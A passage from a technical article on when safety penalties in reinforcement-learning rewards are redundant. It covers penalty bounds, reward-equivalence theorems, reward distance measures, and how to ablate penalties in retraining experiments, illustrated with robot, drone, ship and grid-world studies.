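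The task reward matters just as much. Their second example is a simplified satellite that has to reach a target position without crashing or drifting out of radio range. They calculated the penalty it needs under three task rewards:

- With a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, the satellite needs no penalty, because it can reach the target from any state where failure is avoidable.
- With a reward of 1 for being at about the right distance, whatever its speed, it needs a penalty of 111. It can collect this reward while already on course to fail.
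- With a loss of 1 for moving fast and a further cost for using its thruster, it needs a penalty of 136. Failing can then be cheaper than recovering.

The same penalty is therefore redundant under the first reward and necessary under the other two, even though the satellite and its dynamics don't change. The values are high partly because the discount factor is 0.6, so a penalty ten steps away counts for only 0.6% of its size. They also guarantee safety from every state where failure is avoidable, including states that a satellite starting near its target would never reach.

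The theorem compares the resulting policy only with other safe policies, so a large penalty can still reduce how much of the task the agent completes. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a task in which agents have to fill marked squares on a grid without disturbing other patterns in the way. A safe agent may have to leave this task unfinished.

### A penalty for any task reward

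Sometimes a designer wants to fix the penalty before settling on the task reward. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that depends only on the environment and the range of possible rewards. They consider tasks without discounting in which every run eventually ends in a safe or an unsafe final state. The reward for entering an unsafe state should be lower than what they call the minmax penalty:

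$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps a run can take to finish, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.

The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a largest difference in their chances of ending safely from the same starting state. $C$ is the smallest of these largest differences over all pairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues include every pair of different policies, but two equally safe policies would then make $C$ zero, so the definition seems to work only if it is limited to pairs that differ in safety.

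The formula follows the same logic as the threshold weight. A less safe policy can gain at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in task reward and raises the chance of an unsafe ending by at least $C$ in some state. Dividing the largest possible gain by the smallest possible increase in risk gives a penalty that outweighs any gain.

This makes the bound very cautious. In the example of the shortcut that ends in a crash 10% of the time, with a goal reward of 20, the task reward per step ranges from −1 to 19, the longest route takes 10 steps, and the two policies differ in safety by 0.1. The bound is −20 × 10 / 0.1 = −2,000, although the threshold weight for this task is only 20. The larger penalty would also work for any other task reward in the same range.

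The 2023 paper also claims that any smaller penalty leaves the best policies unsafe for every task reward. The example contradicts this, since a penalty of 21 is enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) restated the result in a poster, also titled *ROSARL*. In the poster's version, the smallest penalty that works for all task rewards lies between two bounds, and estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

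The practical method is much simpler. In the version in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest returns it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty, without estimating $D$ or $C$ separately. This amounts to setting $C = 1$, which the 2023 paper justifies for deterministic environments where the agent can reach a safe goal. In a noisy environment, the penalty may be smaller than the bound.

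### Acceptable crash rates

The minmax penalty assumes that an agent cannot do better by never finishing its task. But if every car trip carries some risk of a crash, a heavy enough penalty makes staying parked the best policy. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect penalties to harm the best policies when nothing can rule out failure.

Knox and colleagues' check, which finds the crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same return, can help a designer see whether a penalty is too small or too large. If a safe trip has a return of $A$, a crash has a return of $-P$ and parking has a return of 0, driving and parking are equal when

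$$p = \frac{A}{A + P}.$$

For the car that gets a return of 10 for a safe trip and −50 for a crash, $p$ is 10/60. The car could crash on one trip in six and still do as well as it would by staying parked, but no operator would accept that crash rate.

Solving for the penalty gives $P = A(1-p)/p$. If the designer would rather park the car than let it crash more than once in 1,000 trips, $P$ has to be at least 9,990. If the best driver that training can produce crashes once in 10,000 trips, $P$ has to stay below 99,990, or parking becomes the best policy.

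A reward can fail this check and still have careful driving as its best policy. Suppose a hasty driver earns 10 for each completed trip and crashes once in 1,000 trips, while a careful driver earns 9.9 and crashes once in 10,000. A penalty of just over 101 per crash makes the careful driver score higher, but at that penalty a car that crashes on one trip in twelve still scores higher than a parked one. The check therefore matters most when the agent can't drive well, because it is still learning or because its new environment offers no safe way to drive.

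### Heavy penalties in training

In theory, a designer who wants no failures could choose a very large penalty without working out its exact size. But Massiani and colleagues warn that their proof no longer holds once a neural network estimates the returns, because changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. A large penalty on failures can then lower the estimated value of nearby safe states. This seems to have happened to the island agent that came to rate every cell as dangerous. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the returns.

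Even without a neural network, a large penalty can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava from 0 to 5 in a small grid world. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, while large ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. A penalty that the agent estimated as it learned balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers made the agent's movements more random, the estimated penalty rose, which fits the formula's dependence on controllability.

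They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards, where a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard algorithm still collided often, and so did two constrained algorithms with the limit set to zero, which in theory should rule out avoidable collisions. Replacing the −1 with the estimated minmax penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered task reward somewhat.

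A larger penalty can also fail because it applies to the wrong event. When Hao raised the robot arm's collision penalty, the average clearance from the pillars changed as follows:

| Reward | Collision penalty per step | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Without proximity term | 0.2 | 9.6 mm |
| Without proximity term | 5 | 9.9 mm |
| Without proximity term | 10 | 17.3 mm |
| With proximity term | 0.2 | 47.9 mm |

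The heaviest penalty reduced collisions with pillars of the training size from 6.5% of attempts to 1.0%. But only 3 of 10 training runs produced more than 20 millimetres of clearance.

A collision penalty of any weight is zero outside the pillar, but the pillars in Hao's simulation drift by up to 15 millimetres. A heavier penalty therefore favours enough clearance to avoid a drifting pillar, but not much more. The proximity term produces a wider margin but makes the path about 19% longer. Hao did not test collision penalties above 10 and notes that a much larger one might produce more clearance or overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal.

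## When two rewards have the same best policies, and in which environments

A designer can ask whether the rewards with and without a penalty are equivalent. Most of the theorems on this come from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. They need to know which rewards lead to the same behaviour, because they cannot tell those rewards apart by observing the agent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for equivalence in environments with finitely many states and actions.

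### Returns as visit counts

In a given environment, every policy has a list of discounted visit counts, one for each possible step from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a next state $s'$:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ s_{t+1} = s').$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hit that is certain to happen on the third step adds 0.81 to the count for that hit. The reward is a list of the same length, with one number for each possible step. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the expected return:

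$$J(\pi) = \eta^\pi \cdot R.$$

The two-route example has no discounting, so we only need to count each route's steps and hits. The detour has 10 steps and no hits. With a delay of $d = 1$, the shortcut has 7 steps and one hit. If each step costs 1 and each hit costs $w$, the shortcut's return is $-7 - w$, leaving out the goal reward.

The visit counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. They therefore stay the same when a penalty is deleted from the reward list, but change in a new environment even if the reward list does not.

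### Changes that leave the best policies alone

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number never changes how it ranks policies. Other, less obvious changes also preserve this ranking, but most do so only under certain conditions.

Potential shaping gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run, the added terms cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. The return of every run from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that two rewards differ by potential shaping if their returns differ by the same amount on every run from a starting state.

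Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a form of shaping if runs never end, but not if the agent can end them early. Suppose one designer subtracts 0.5 for each step with a forbidden contact and another adds 0.5 for each step without one. The two rewards differ by 0.5 per step. They rank policies identically if all runs have the same length, but if a crash ends the run, the second also gives the agent an incentive to survive longer.

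A second harmless change moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and Abate call this S'-redistribution. Take the narrow route from the previous section, which takes 9 steps and has a 10% chance of a touch. A penalty of 5 per touch lowers the return by 0.5 on average, so the designer could instead subtract 0.5 every time the agent enters the narrow part. Every policy keeps its expected return, and the narrow route, at −9.5, is still better than the detour, at −10. But if the floor becomes slippery and the chance of a touch rises to 40%, the penalty per touch lowers the return by 2 on average and the detour becomes better, while under the fixed penalty of 0.5 the narrow route stays better.

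Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for steps that never happen. Deleting the ship's collision penalty is therefore a redistribution, but only while the safety filter prevents every collision.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The condition for having the same best policies is weaker. There must be a function $\psi$ that gives each state a number such that

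$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\big] \le \psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the random next state, and $\psi(s)$ turns out to be the best return available from $s$ under $R_2$. The condition therefore requires both rewards to have the same best actions in every state, but $R_2$ can make the other actions worse by any amount.

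| Change to the reward | What it preserves | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Ranking of all policies | Nothing |
| Potential shaping | Ranking of all policies | Discount factor |
| Redistribution over next states | Ranking of all policies | Dynamics |
| Any other change that meets the condition on $\psi$ | Best policies only | Dynamics and discount factor |

### The obstacle penalty

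An obstacle penalty is generally not potential shaping, because it lowers the return only of runs that hit the obstacle. To turn it into shaping, the designer would have to give the lost reward back later in the run. If the state of touching the obstacle has a potential of $-w$ and there is no discounting, the agent loses $w$ on contact and gets $w$ back when it moves away. Such a term might affect learning but could not deter a hit under any dynamics. A penalty for a crash that ends the run can't be offset this way, because the agent has no later step in which to get the reward back. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* accordingly requires a potential of zero in states that end the run.

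Deleting a penalty for hitting an obstacle is a redistribution if the hit never happens. In most other cases where the penalty is redundant, deleting it preserves only which policies are best, and only in the given environment.

The two-route example illustrates the condition on $\psi$. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the agent commits to a route at the start. With the penalty, the detour is best at both $d = 6$ and $d = 1$, so $\psi$ at the start must equal the detour's return without the penalty, which is −10. At $d = 6$, the shortcut's return without the penalty is −12, which is below −10, so the condition holds. At $d = 1$, it is −7, which is above −10, so the condition fails. The two cases have the same pair of rewards and differ only in their dynamics.

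The condition is stricter if the agent can turn back. Suppose the agent is already two steps into the shortcut at $d = 6$. Going on takes 4 more steps plus a delay of 6, or 10 in total. Turning back takes 2 steps and the detour another 10, or 12 in total. Without a penalty, the agent should go on and hit the obstacle, but with a penalty above 2 it should turn back. The threshold weight is 0 at the start and 2 in this state.

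Skalse and Abate require a best policy to choose a best action in every state, even in states it never visits, so by their definition deleting the penalty of 5 changes the best policy here. An agent that always starts at the beginning and never leaves its route would behave the same without the penalty. If the agent can start elsewhere or be pushed off its route, the designer has to check the threshold in those states too.

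### Agreement in one environment proves little about another

Skalse and Abate also study rewards that are inferred from behaviour in one environment and used in another. They prove that if the dynamics differ, even in a single state, the inferred reward may have the wrong best policies in the second environment. In the worst case, two rewards that are indistinguishable in the first environment are exact opposites in the second.

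They illustrate this with a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards give the same values with reversed signs for the mirror-image moves to the left, and 0 for moving straight up or down, they have the same average for every action. Without slipping, trying to go right always moves the agent straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An agent maximizing the first reward would therefore go right, and one maximizing the second would go left.

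*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* also shows that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, redistributing reward across next states can set an action's expected reward to any value without affecting anything in the old environment. This requires the reward to depend on the next state. A collision penalty usually does, because the same action may or may not end in a collision.

The guarantee for potential shaping fails in a similar way when the discount factor changes. Suppose a designer adds 90 to the reward for one step and subtracts 100 from the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is worth 90 and cancels the gain. With a factor of 0.99, the loss is worth 99, so any policy that takes these two steps is 9 worse off. A refunded obstacle penalty is therefore neutral only at the discount factor the designer used to calculate the refund.

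These are worst-case results about someone who sees only the behaviour. They do not show that a small change in the environment usually makes a redundant penalty necessary. In the two-route example, deleting the penalty is harmless from the start at any delay above 4, so reducing the delay from 6 to 5 makes no difference. A designer who has both rewards and knows the new dynamics can repeat the calculation, but one who knows only that two agents behaved the same in training can't conclude that their rewards agree anywhere else.

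### Omissions that never reverse a preference

A stricter test is whether leaving out a term ever reverses the order of two policies, even policies far from the best. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. One reward is a simplification of another if it turns some strict preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie.

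Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward reverses no preference. Leaving out the bedroom as well makes the robot rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the full reward ranks it below. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe when the omitted details together matter less than any single remaining detail.

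For an obstacle penalty, we can extend the $d = 6$ example with a third route, a longer detour that takes 14 steps and avoids the obstacle.

| Route | No penalty | Penalty 2 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Shortcut | −12 | −14 | −17 |
| Long detour | −14 | −14 | −14 |

The detour is the best route in every column. With a penalty of 5, the long detour beats the shortcut. Reducing the penalty to 2 makes those two routes tie, so for these three routes the reduced reward is a simplification of the original. Deleting the penalty puts the shortcut ahead of the long detour, which makes the original reward and the reward without a penalty hackable even though they have the same best route.

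Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, a reward can form an unhackable pair with another reward that is neither equivalent to it nor indifferent between all the policies. Their proof gradually changes the original reward toward one that reverses some preference. Just before a preference reverses, the two policies tie, as the shortcut and the long detour do at a penalty of 2. The proof seems to need at least three policies, because with only two, a tie would leave the reward indifferent between all of them.

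The designer has little choice about which policies tie. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For each of those 12, a simplification can tie only one particular pair without tying all four policies.

If the agent can also choose among routes at random, any penalty on the shortcut changes how the reward ranks policies. A penalty of 1 lowers the shortcut's return from −12 to −13, which leaves the order of the three routes unchanged. But a policy that takes the detour 40% of the time and the long detour otherwise has an expected return of −12.4, so it ranks below the shortcut without the penalty and above it with the penalty. However small the penalty, some mixture of the two safe routes has an expected return between the shortcut's returns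 with and without it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of visit counts. If two sets of weights point in different directions, and the policies fill a region of the space of visit counts, then the two rewards rank some nearby pair of policies in opposite orders. The same is true among nearly best policies, because these fill a region too. In the example, a policy that takes the detour 99% of the time and the shortcut 1% has a return of −10.02 without a penalty and −10.07 with a penalty of 5. Replacing the shortcut with the long detour gives −10.04 in both cases, so the penalty reverses the order of the two policies.

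A penalty can be redundant for the best policies and still fail the strict test, which requires that deleting it leave the order of all policies unchanged. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points fill a shape with flat sides and corners, and the best policy is the corner farthest in a direction set by the reward. Deleting a penalty changes that direction. A small change usually leaves the same corner farthest out, but it changes the order of other points.

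Deleting the penalty sometimes leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the hit can't happen, no policy's return changes. The ranking also stays the same if only hits affect how long the agent takes. Suppose every route takes 10 steps and each hit adds a delay of $d$. The return is then $-10 - dU$ without the penalty and $-10 - (d + w)U$ with it, where $U$ is the expected number of hits. Both rewards rank policies by $U$ alone, as long as $d$ is above zero. This would no longer hold if a route through the obstacle were shorter.

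Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through or where it will stop. Without the penalty, for instance, training could settle on the shortcut if the agent never discovers the 10-step detour. But they concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since two rewards can be hackable without causing trouble in practice. They suggest that future work could ignore disagreements below a certain size.

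### What reward distances can tell a designer

When an environment is too large for anyone to compute its best policies, a designer might want a single number for how much two rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues introduced such a measure, EPIC, in 2020. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, explain how it works and propose a successor. EPIC first removes any potential shaping by adjusting each reward with averages over random states and actions:

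$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The random states $S$ and $S'$ are independent, so EPIC also evaluates the reward for steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, an example from Wulfe and colleagues. A learned reward is unreliable for such steps because its training data contain nothing like them. Their successor to EPIC, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to draw next states that are at least close to possible. In two simulated tasks, one with several agents navigating and one with a robot arm, DARD was better than EPIC at predicting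 how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform.

A hand-written penalty has a known value everywhere, so the choice between EPIC and DARD depends more on whether the dynamics may change. If a filter prevents all collisions, deleting the collision penalty can still affect the EPIC distance but should have little effect on the DARD distance. DARD's low sensitivity is an advantage if the filter will always be on, but if someone may switch it off, the penalty matters and DARD can fail to show that it was deleted.

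Neither distance can tell a designer whether a penalty is redundant for the best policies. To see this, we can treat the three routes as three actions in a single decision and give each the same weight. Deleting a penalty of 5 then gives the following distances:

| Delay on the shortcut | Correlation | Distance | Best route after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 6$ | 0.57 | 0.46 | Detour, as before |
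| $d = 1$ | 0.57 | 0.46 | Shortcut |

The deletion changes the best route in only one of the two cases, but the distance is the same in both. The distance summarises the differences across all the sampled steps, whereas the best policy depends on which option ranks highest.

Skalse and Abate propose a family of measures called STARC, with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way under the given dynamics and discount factor. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss that can result from improving a policy according to the wrong reward. EPIC has an upper bound, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove one for DARD. But a STARC distance also depends on the ranking of all policies, and for the single decision above, one version gives the same 0.46 in both cases. A designer can take a small distance as reassurance that deleting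 a penalty won't do much harm in that environment, but a large distance doesn't show that the penalty is needed.

All these measures also need a reference reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that EPIC can't show whether a learned reward is correct unless a correct one is available for comparison. A designer deciding whether to delete a penalty can use the original reward as the reference, but the distance won't show whether the penalty was the right size.

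Jenner and Gleave inspect a reward without needing a reference reward. They search for the potential shaping that makes the reward simplest, for example by bringing as many values as possible close to zero. In a 10-by-10 grid world, this removed several kinds of added shaping and approximately recovered the original reward, which was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. A designer could use the same method to check whether a complicated safety term contains anything besides shaping. Anything that remains may affect the best policies under some dynamics.

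Jenner and Gleave note that potential shaping can make a training problem easier or harder, so even two rewards that rank all policies identically can produce different learned policies.

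## Removing the penalty and retraining

Most training environments are too large for anyone to compute the best policies, but a designer can delete the penalty, train again and compare the results. This removal test, called an "ablation" in the literature, shows what happens to learned policies, but the result also depends on the learner, the number of training runs and what the designer measures.

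### Running the test

Before training, the designer should write down which behaviour has to stay the same and how large a change would be acceptable. The test then has five steps:

1. Set the penalty weight to zero and keep everything else the same, including the algorithm, its settings, the number of training steps, the starting policy and the rule for ending episodes.
2. Train several times with each reward, using a different random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) each time.
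3. Run all the policies on the same new episodes, under the conditions in which the system will be used.
4. Count the unsafe events and measure the task return.
5. Check whether the differences lie within the acceptable range.

Removing the penalty can easily change something else by accident. The same line of code may both subtract the penalty and end the episode, so deleting it also lets the agent collect reward after a crash. Training software also often divides rewards by their recent spread. A heavy penalty widens that spread and shrinks every other term, so deleting the penalty makes the scaled goal reward larger.

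In the fourth step, the designer has to leave the penalty out of both returns. Otherwise, two agents that behave identically could have different returns.

### How many episodes and training runs

A test may find no significant difference only because it was too small. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The designer chooses a margin, calculates a confidence interval for the difference, and treats the policies as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. For collisions, only the upper end of the interval matters, since a drop in collisions after the penalty is removed is no reason to keep it.

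Suppose policies trained with the penalty collide in 1% of episodes, and the designer will delete it only if the test rules out a doubling, which is an increase of one percentage point. The number of test episodes needed for each reward is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $p = 0.01$ is the collision rate and $\delta = 0.01$ is the margin. Setting $z_\alpha = 1.645$ limits to 5% the chance of approving a deletion that in fact doubles the rate. Setting $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives an 80% chance of approving a deletion that changes nothing. The result is

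$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 0.0198}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}225.$$

The formula is rough here because it relies on a normal approximation, and the designer would expect only about 12 collisions with each reward. It also fixes the margin at one percentage point in advance. Showing that the rate has less than doubled, whatever the original rate turns out to be, takes about 2,600 episodes for each reward.

A test with 100 episodes is much too small. If the policy without the penalty collides once in 100 episodes, its true collision rate could be as high as 4.7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

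The calculation also assumes that every training run with the same reward produces the same collision rate. If the rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $k$ runs per reward and $m$ test episodes per run are enough when

$$2\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{km}\right] \le \frac{\delta^2}{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ at half a percentage point, the requirements are:

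| Training runs per reward | Test episodes per run | Total episodes per reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no number is enough | – |
| 5 | 642 | 3,210 |
| 10 | 178 | 1,780 |
| 20 | 73 | 1,460 |

Running extra episodes measures each policy more precisely but doesn't show what another training run would have produced. With only five runs, the designer also has a poor estimate of $\sigma$, so they need somewhat more data than the table shows.

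### Counting collisions as well as successes

In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to steer indoor robots of many sizes to objects such as a chair. The reward was 10 for reaching the object, plus a reward for getting closer, minus 0.01 for every step. The only important effect of a collision in their simulator is wasted time, which the step penalty already penalizes, so they expected that penalty to teach the policy to avoid collisions.

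They also trained a version with a collision penalty of 0.1, and compared the two on 2,000 random robot bodies in 2,000 scenes:

| Measure | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the object | 67.62% | 66.33% |
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |

The penalty looks redundant only if success is the sole measure. The success rates with and without it differ by 1.3 percentage points (standard error about 1.5), but the share of collision-free episodes is 13.7 points higher with it (standard error about 1.6). These standard errors reflect only the choice of test episodes. The published comparison gives one figure for each reward and no spread across training runs, so part of the difference could come from the random seed.

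The sizes of the terms suggest why lost time was not enough to discourage collisions. If a collision wastes one step and we ignore discounting, it lowers the return by 0.01 without the penalty, so a detour of one extra step brings no gain. With the penalty, it lowers the return by 0.11, so a detour of up to ten extra steps is worthwhile. Discounting narrows the gap, because a delay also reduces the value of the goal reward.

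A policy may also keep colliding because it lacks the information to predict collisions. Eftekhar and colleagues gave the policy the robot's dimensions without adding a penalty, and the collision rate was 8.0%, no better than before. They suggest that the camera images may already contain most of this information, or that many collisions involve objects the robot never sees. But the version with the penalty shows that the policy could have avoided many of the collisions.

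Before reinforcement learning, the policy had also learned to imitate planned paths that kept away from obstacles, but this did not make the later penalty redundant.

A difference in safety may again not show up in the return. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadcopter to follow a figure of eight, with five seeds for each reward. The drone had to stay inside an area 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would break the limits. In runs trained and tested without a safety filter, they compared no penalty with a penalty of 0.1 for each step that broke a limit. The task return in tests, out of a possible 250, was 222.1 without the penalty and 222.2 with it, but during training the drone broke a limit on 82.8% of steps without the penalty and 67.0% with it.

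A count of unsafe events can miss unsafe commands that a safety mechanism blocks. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained an industrial arm that rejects any command its joints can't carry out or that would exceed a speed limit. The arm stays where it is for that step, so it loses only time. A designer testing a penalty on such commands would have to count the rejected ones, because the arm never carries them out.

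### Testing without the safety filter

The drone experiments also show how much the test conditions matter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a safety filter, they penalised the drone according to how much the filter had to correct its commands. They compared several weights for this penalty, and the results for two of them were:

| Weight of the correction penalty | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
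|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The lighter penalty seems to do no harm with the filter on, but the drone trained with it could hardly follow the path when the filter was off. All the drones broke some limits without the filter, though those trained with heavier penalties broke fewer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues intend the filter to stay on, so the first column of returns is the relevant one for their purpose. A designer who expects the filter to fail or be switched off needs the second column.

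At an intermediate weight of 1, the return with the filter off averaged 31.2, with a standard deviation of 44.8 across seeds and starting positions. A single training run could have produced almost any result from complete failure to moderate success.

### Penalties that can replace each other

The ship-steering experiment, in which agents trained with a filter and were tested without it, included two penalties that could teach the ship to avoid obstacles. The collision-risk penalty used distance measurements and grew as the ship approached an obstacle. The filter penalty grew with the size of the filter's corrections. The authors of *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* trained agents with every combination of the two and tested each in 100 environments:

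| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Collision risk and filter | 99% |
| Collision risk only | 99% |
| Filter only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

A designer could delete the filter penalty from the full reward and see no change. Deleting only the collision-risk penalty lowers the rate to 94%, but with 100 episodes that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A designer who tested each penalty separately might therefore conclude that both are redundant and delete them, and the ship would then collide in 77% of episodes.

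Each penalty is close to redundant as long as the other remains, so after deleting one term, the designer should repeat the test on the new reward before deleting another. Training with every combination, as in the ship experiment, is better if there is enough computing time.

The results for one deletion at a time are also imprecise. The agents with and without the filter penalty each collided once in 100 episodes, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 4.7%. But the drop to 23% is far too large to be explained by the chance selection of test environments.

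### Adding penalties one at a time

Researchers often add terms in sequence instead of removing them from the complete reward. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, did this with a driving system built on a language model. The system first learned to drive by imitation. It then practised in the CARLA simulator with a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a penalised event and 0 otherwise. Any penalised event also ended the episode. They tested the system on a benchmark of 220 short routes:

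| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.30% |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 50.70% |
| Plus a penalty for running red lights | 51.47% |
| Plus a penalty for leaving the road or route | 51.85% |
| Plus a penalty for ignoring stop signs | 55.09% |

Comparing the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the collision penalty, because the first system had no reinforcement learning. Measuring that effect would require a system trained by reinforcement learning with only the reward for reaching the destination. Adding a penalised event also seems to have added a condition that ends the episode, so the later rows may combine the effects of two changes.

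The order in which the terms were added also matters. The stop-sign penalty brought the largest gain, 3.24 points, but it was the last of the four to be added. The ship experiment shows that a term can have a large effect on its own and almost none once another is present. The sequence therefore doesn't show what would happen if a designer deleted the collision penalty from the complete reward.

A gain of 3.24 points also amounts to only about seven of the 220 routes. If each figure comes from a single pass over the routes, its standard error is about 3.4 points. The scores for individual driving skills changed erratically too. The overtaking score fell from 71.11% to 57.77% when the red-light penalty was added, and rose to 73.33% with the next penalty. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting reward signals, but chance could also explain it.

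Collision counts were not reported for these comparisons. The closest measure is the Driving Score, which falls with each infraction. It was 75.85 after imitation alone and 75.41 after practice with the collision penalty, which gives no sign of fewer infractions. It rose to 78.04 with all four penalties.

### Skill does not replace a penalty

An older experiment, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), gives some evidence that a more capable agent does not need fewer penalties, even if it makes fewer mistakes. It uses a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It can damage fragile green patterns on the way, but this does not affect the reward.

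Damage to the green patterns fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agent learned to concentrate on its task. After that, the agent became better and more efficient at the task but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley mention the agent's mistakes as one cause of the remaining damage, but consider the reward more important. Walking through a green pattern is often the quickest route, and the reward doesn't penalize it. More training can remove the mistakes, but it also makes the agent better at finding such routes.

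They then trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, except the agent's own cell and its goals. They tested each agent on 100 levels, some containing yellow patterns that grow at random. All scores below are fractions of the largest possible value.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
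| Build, static level | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Build, static level | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove, static level | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Remove, static level | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Build, random growth | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Build, random growth | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Remove, random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove, random growth | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In static levels, the penalty reduced damage and slightly reduced how much of the task the agent completed. In levels with random growth, the agent completed much less of the task. In the removal task, the penalty reduced damage to green patterns but also led the agent to destroy most of the yellow patterns, because new growth counted as a change from the starting state.

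The penalty failed altogether in a third kind of level, where the agent only had to reach an exit. A penalty of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7%, while damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Removing the penalty would have clearly improved results in these levels but increased damage in the static ones.

Each result comes from one trained agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how results vary between seeds. Still, the effects on the exit task and the yellow patterns are large enough to take seriously. Wainwright and Eckersley could detect these effects because they scored damage separately from the penalty. If they had counted only changes from the starting state, an agent that destroyed all new growth would have looked safe.

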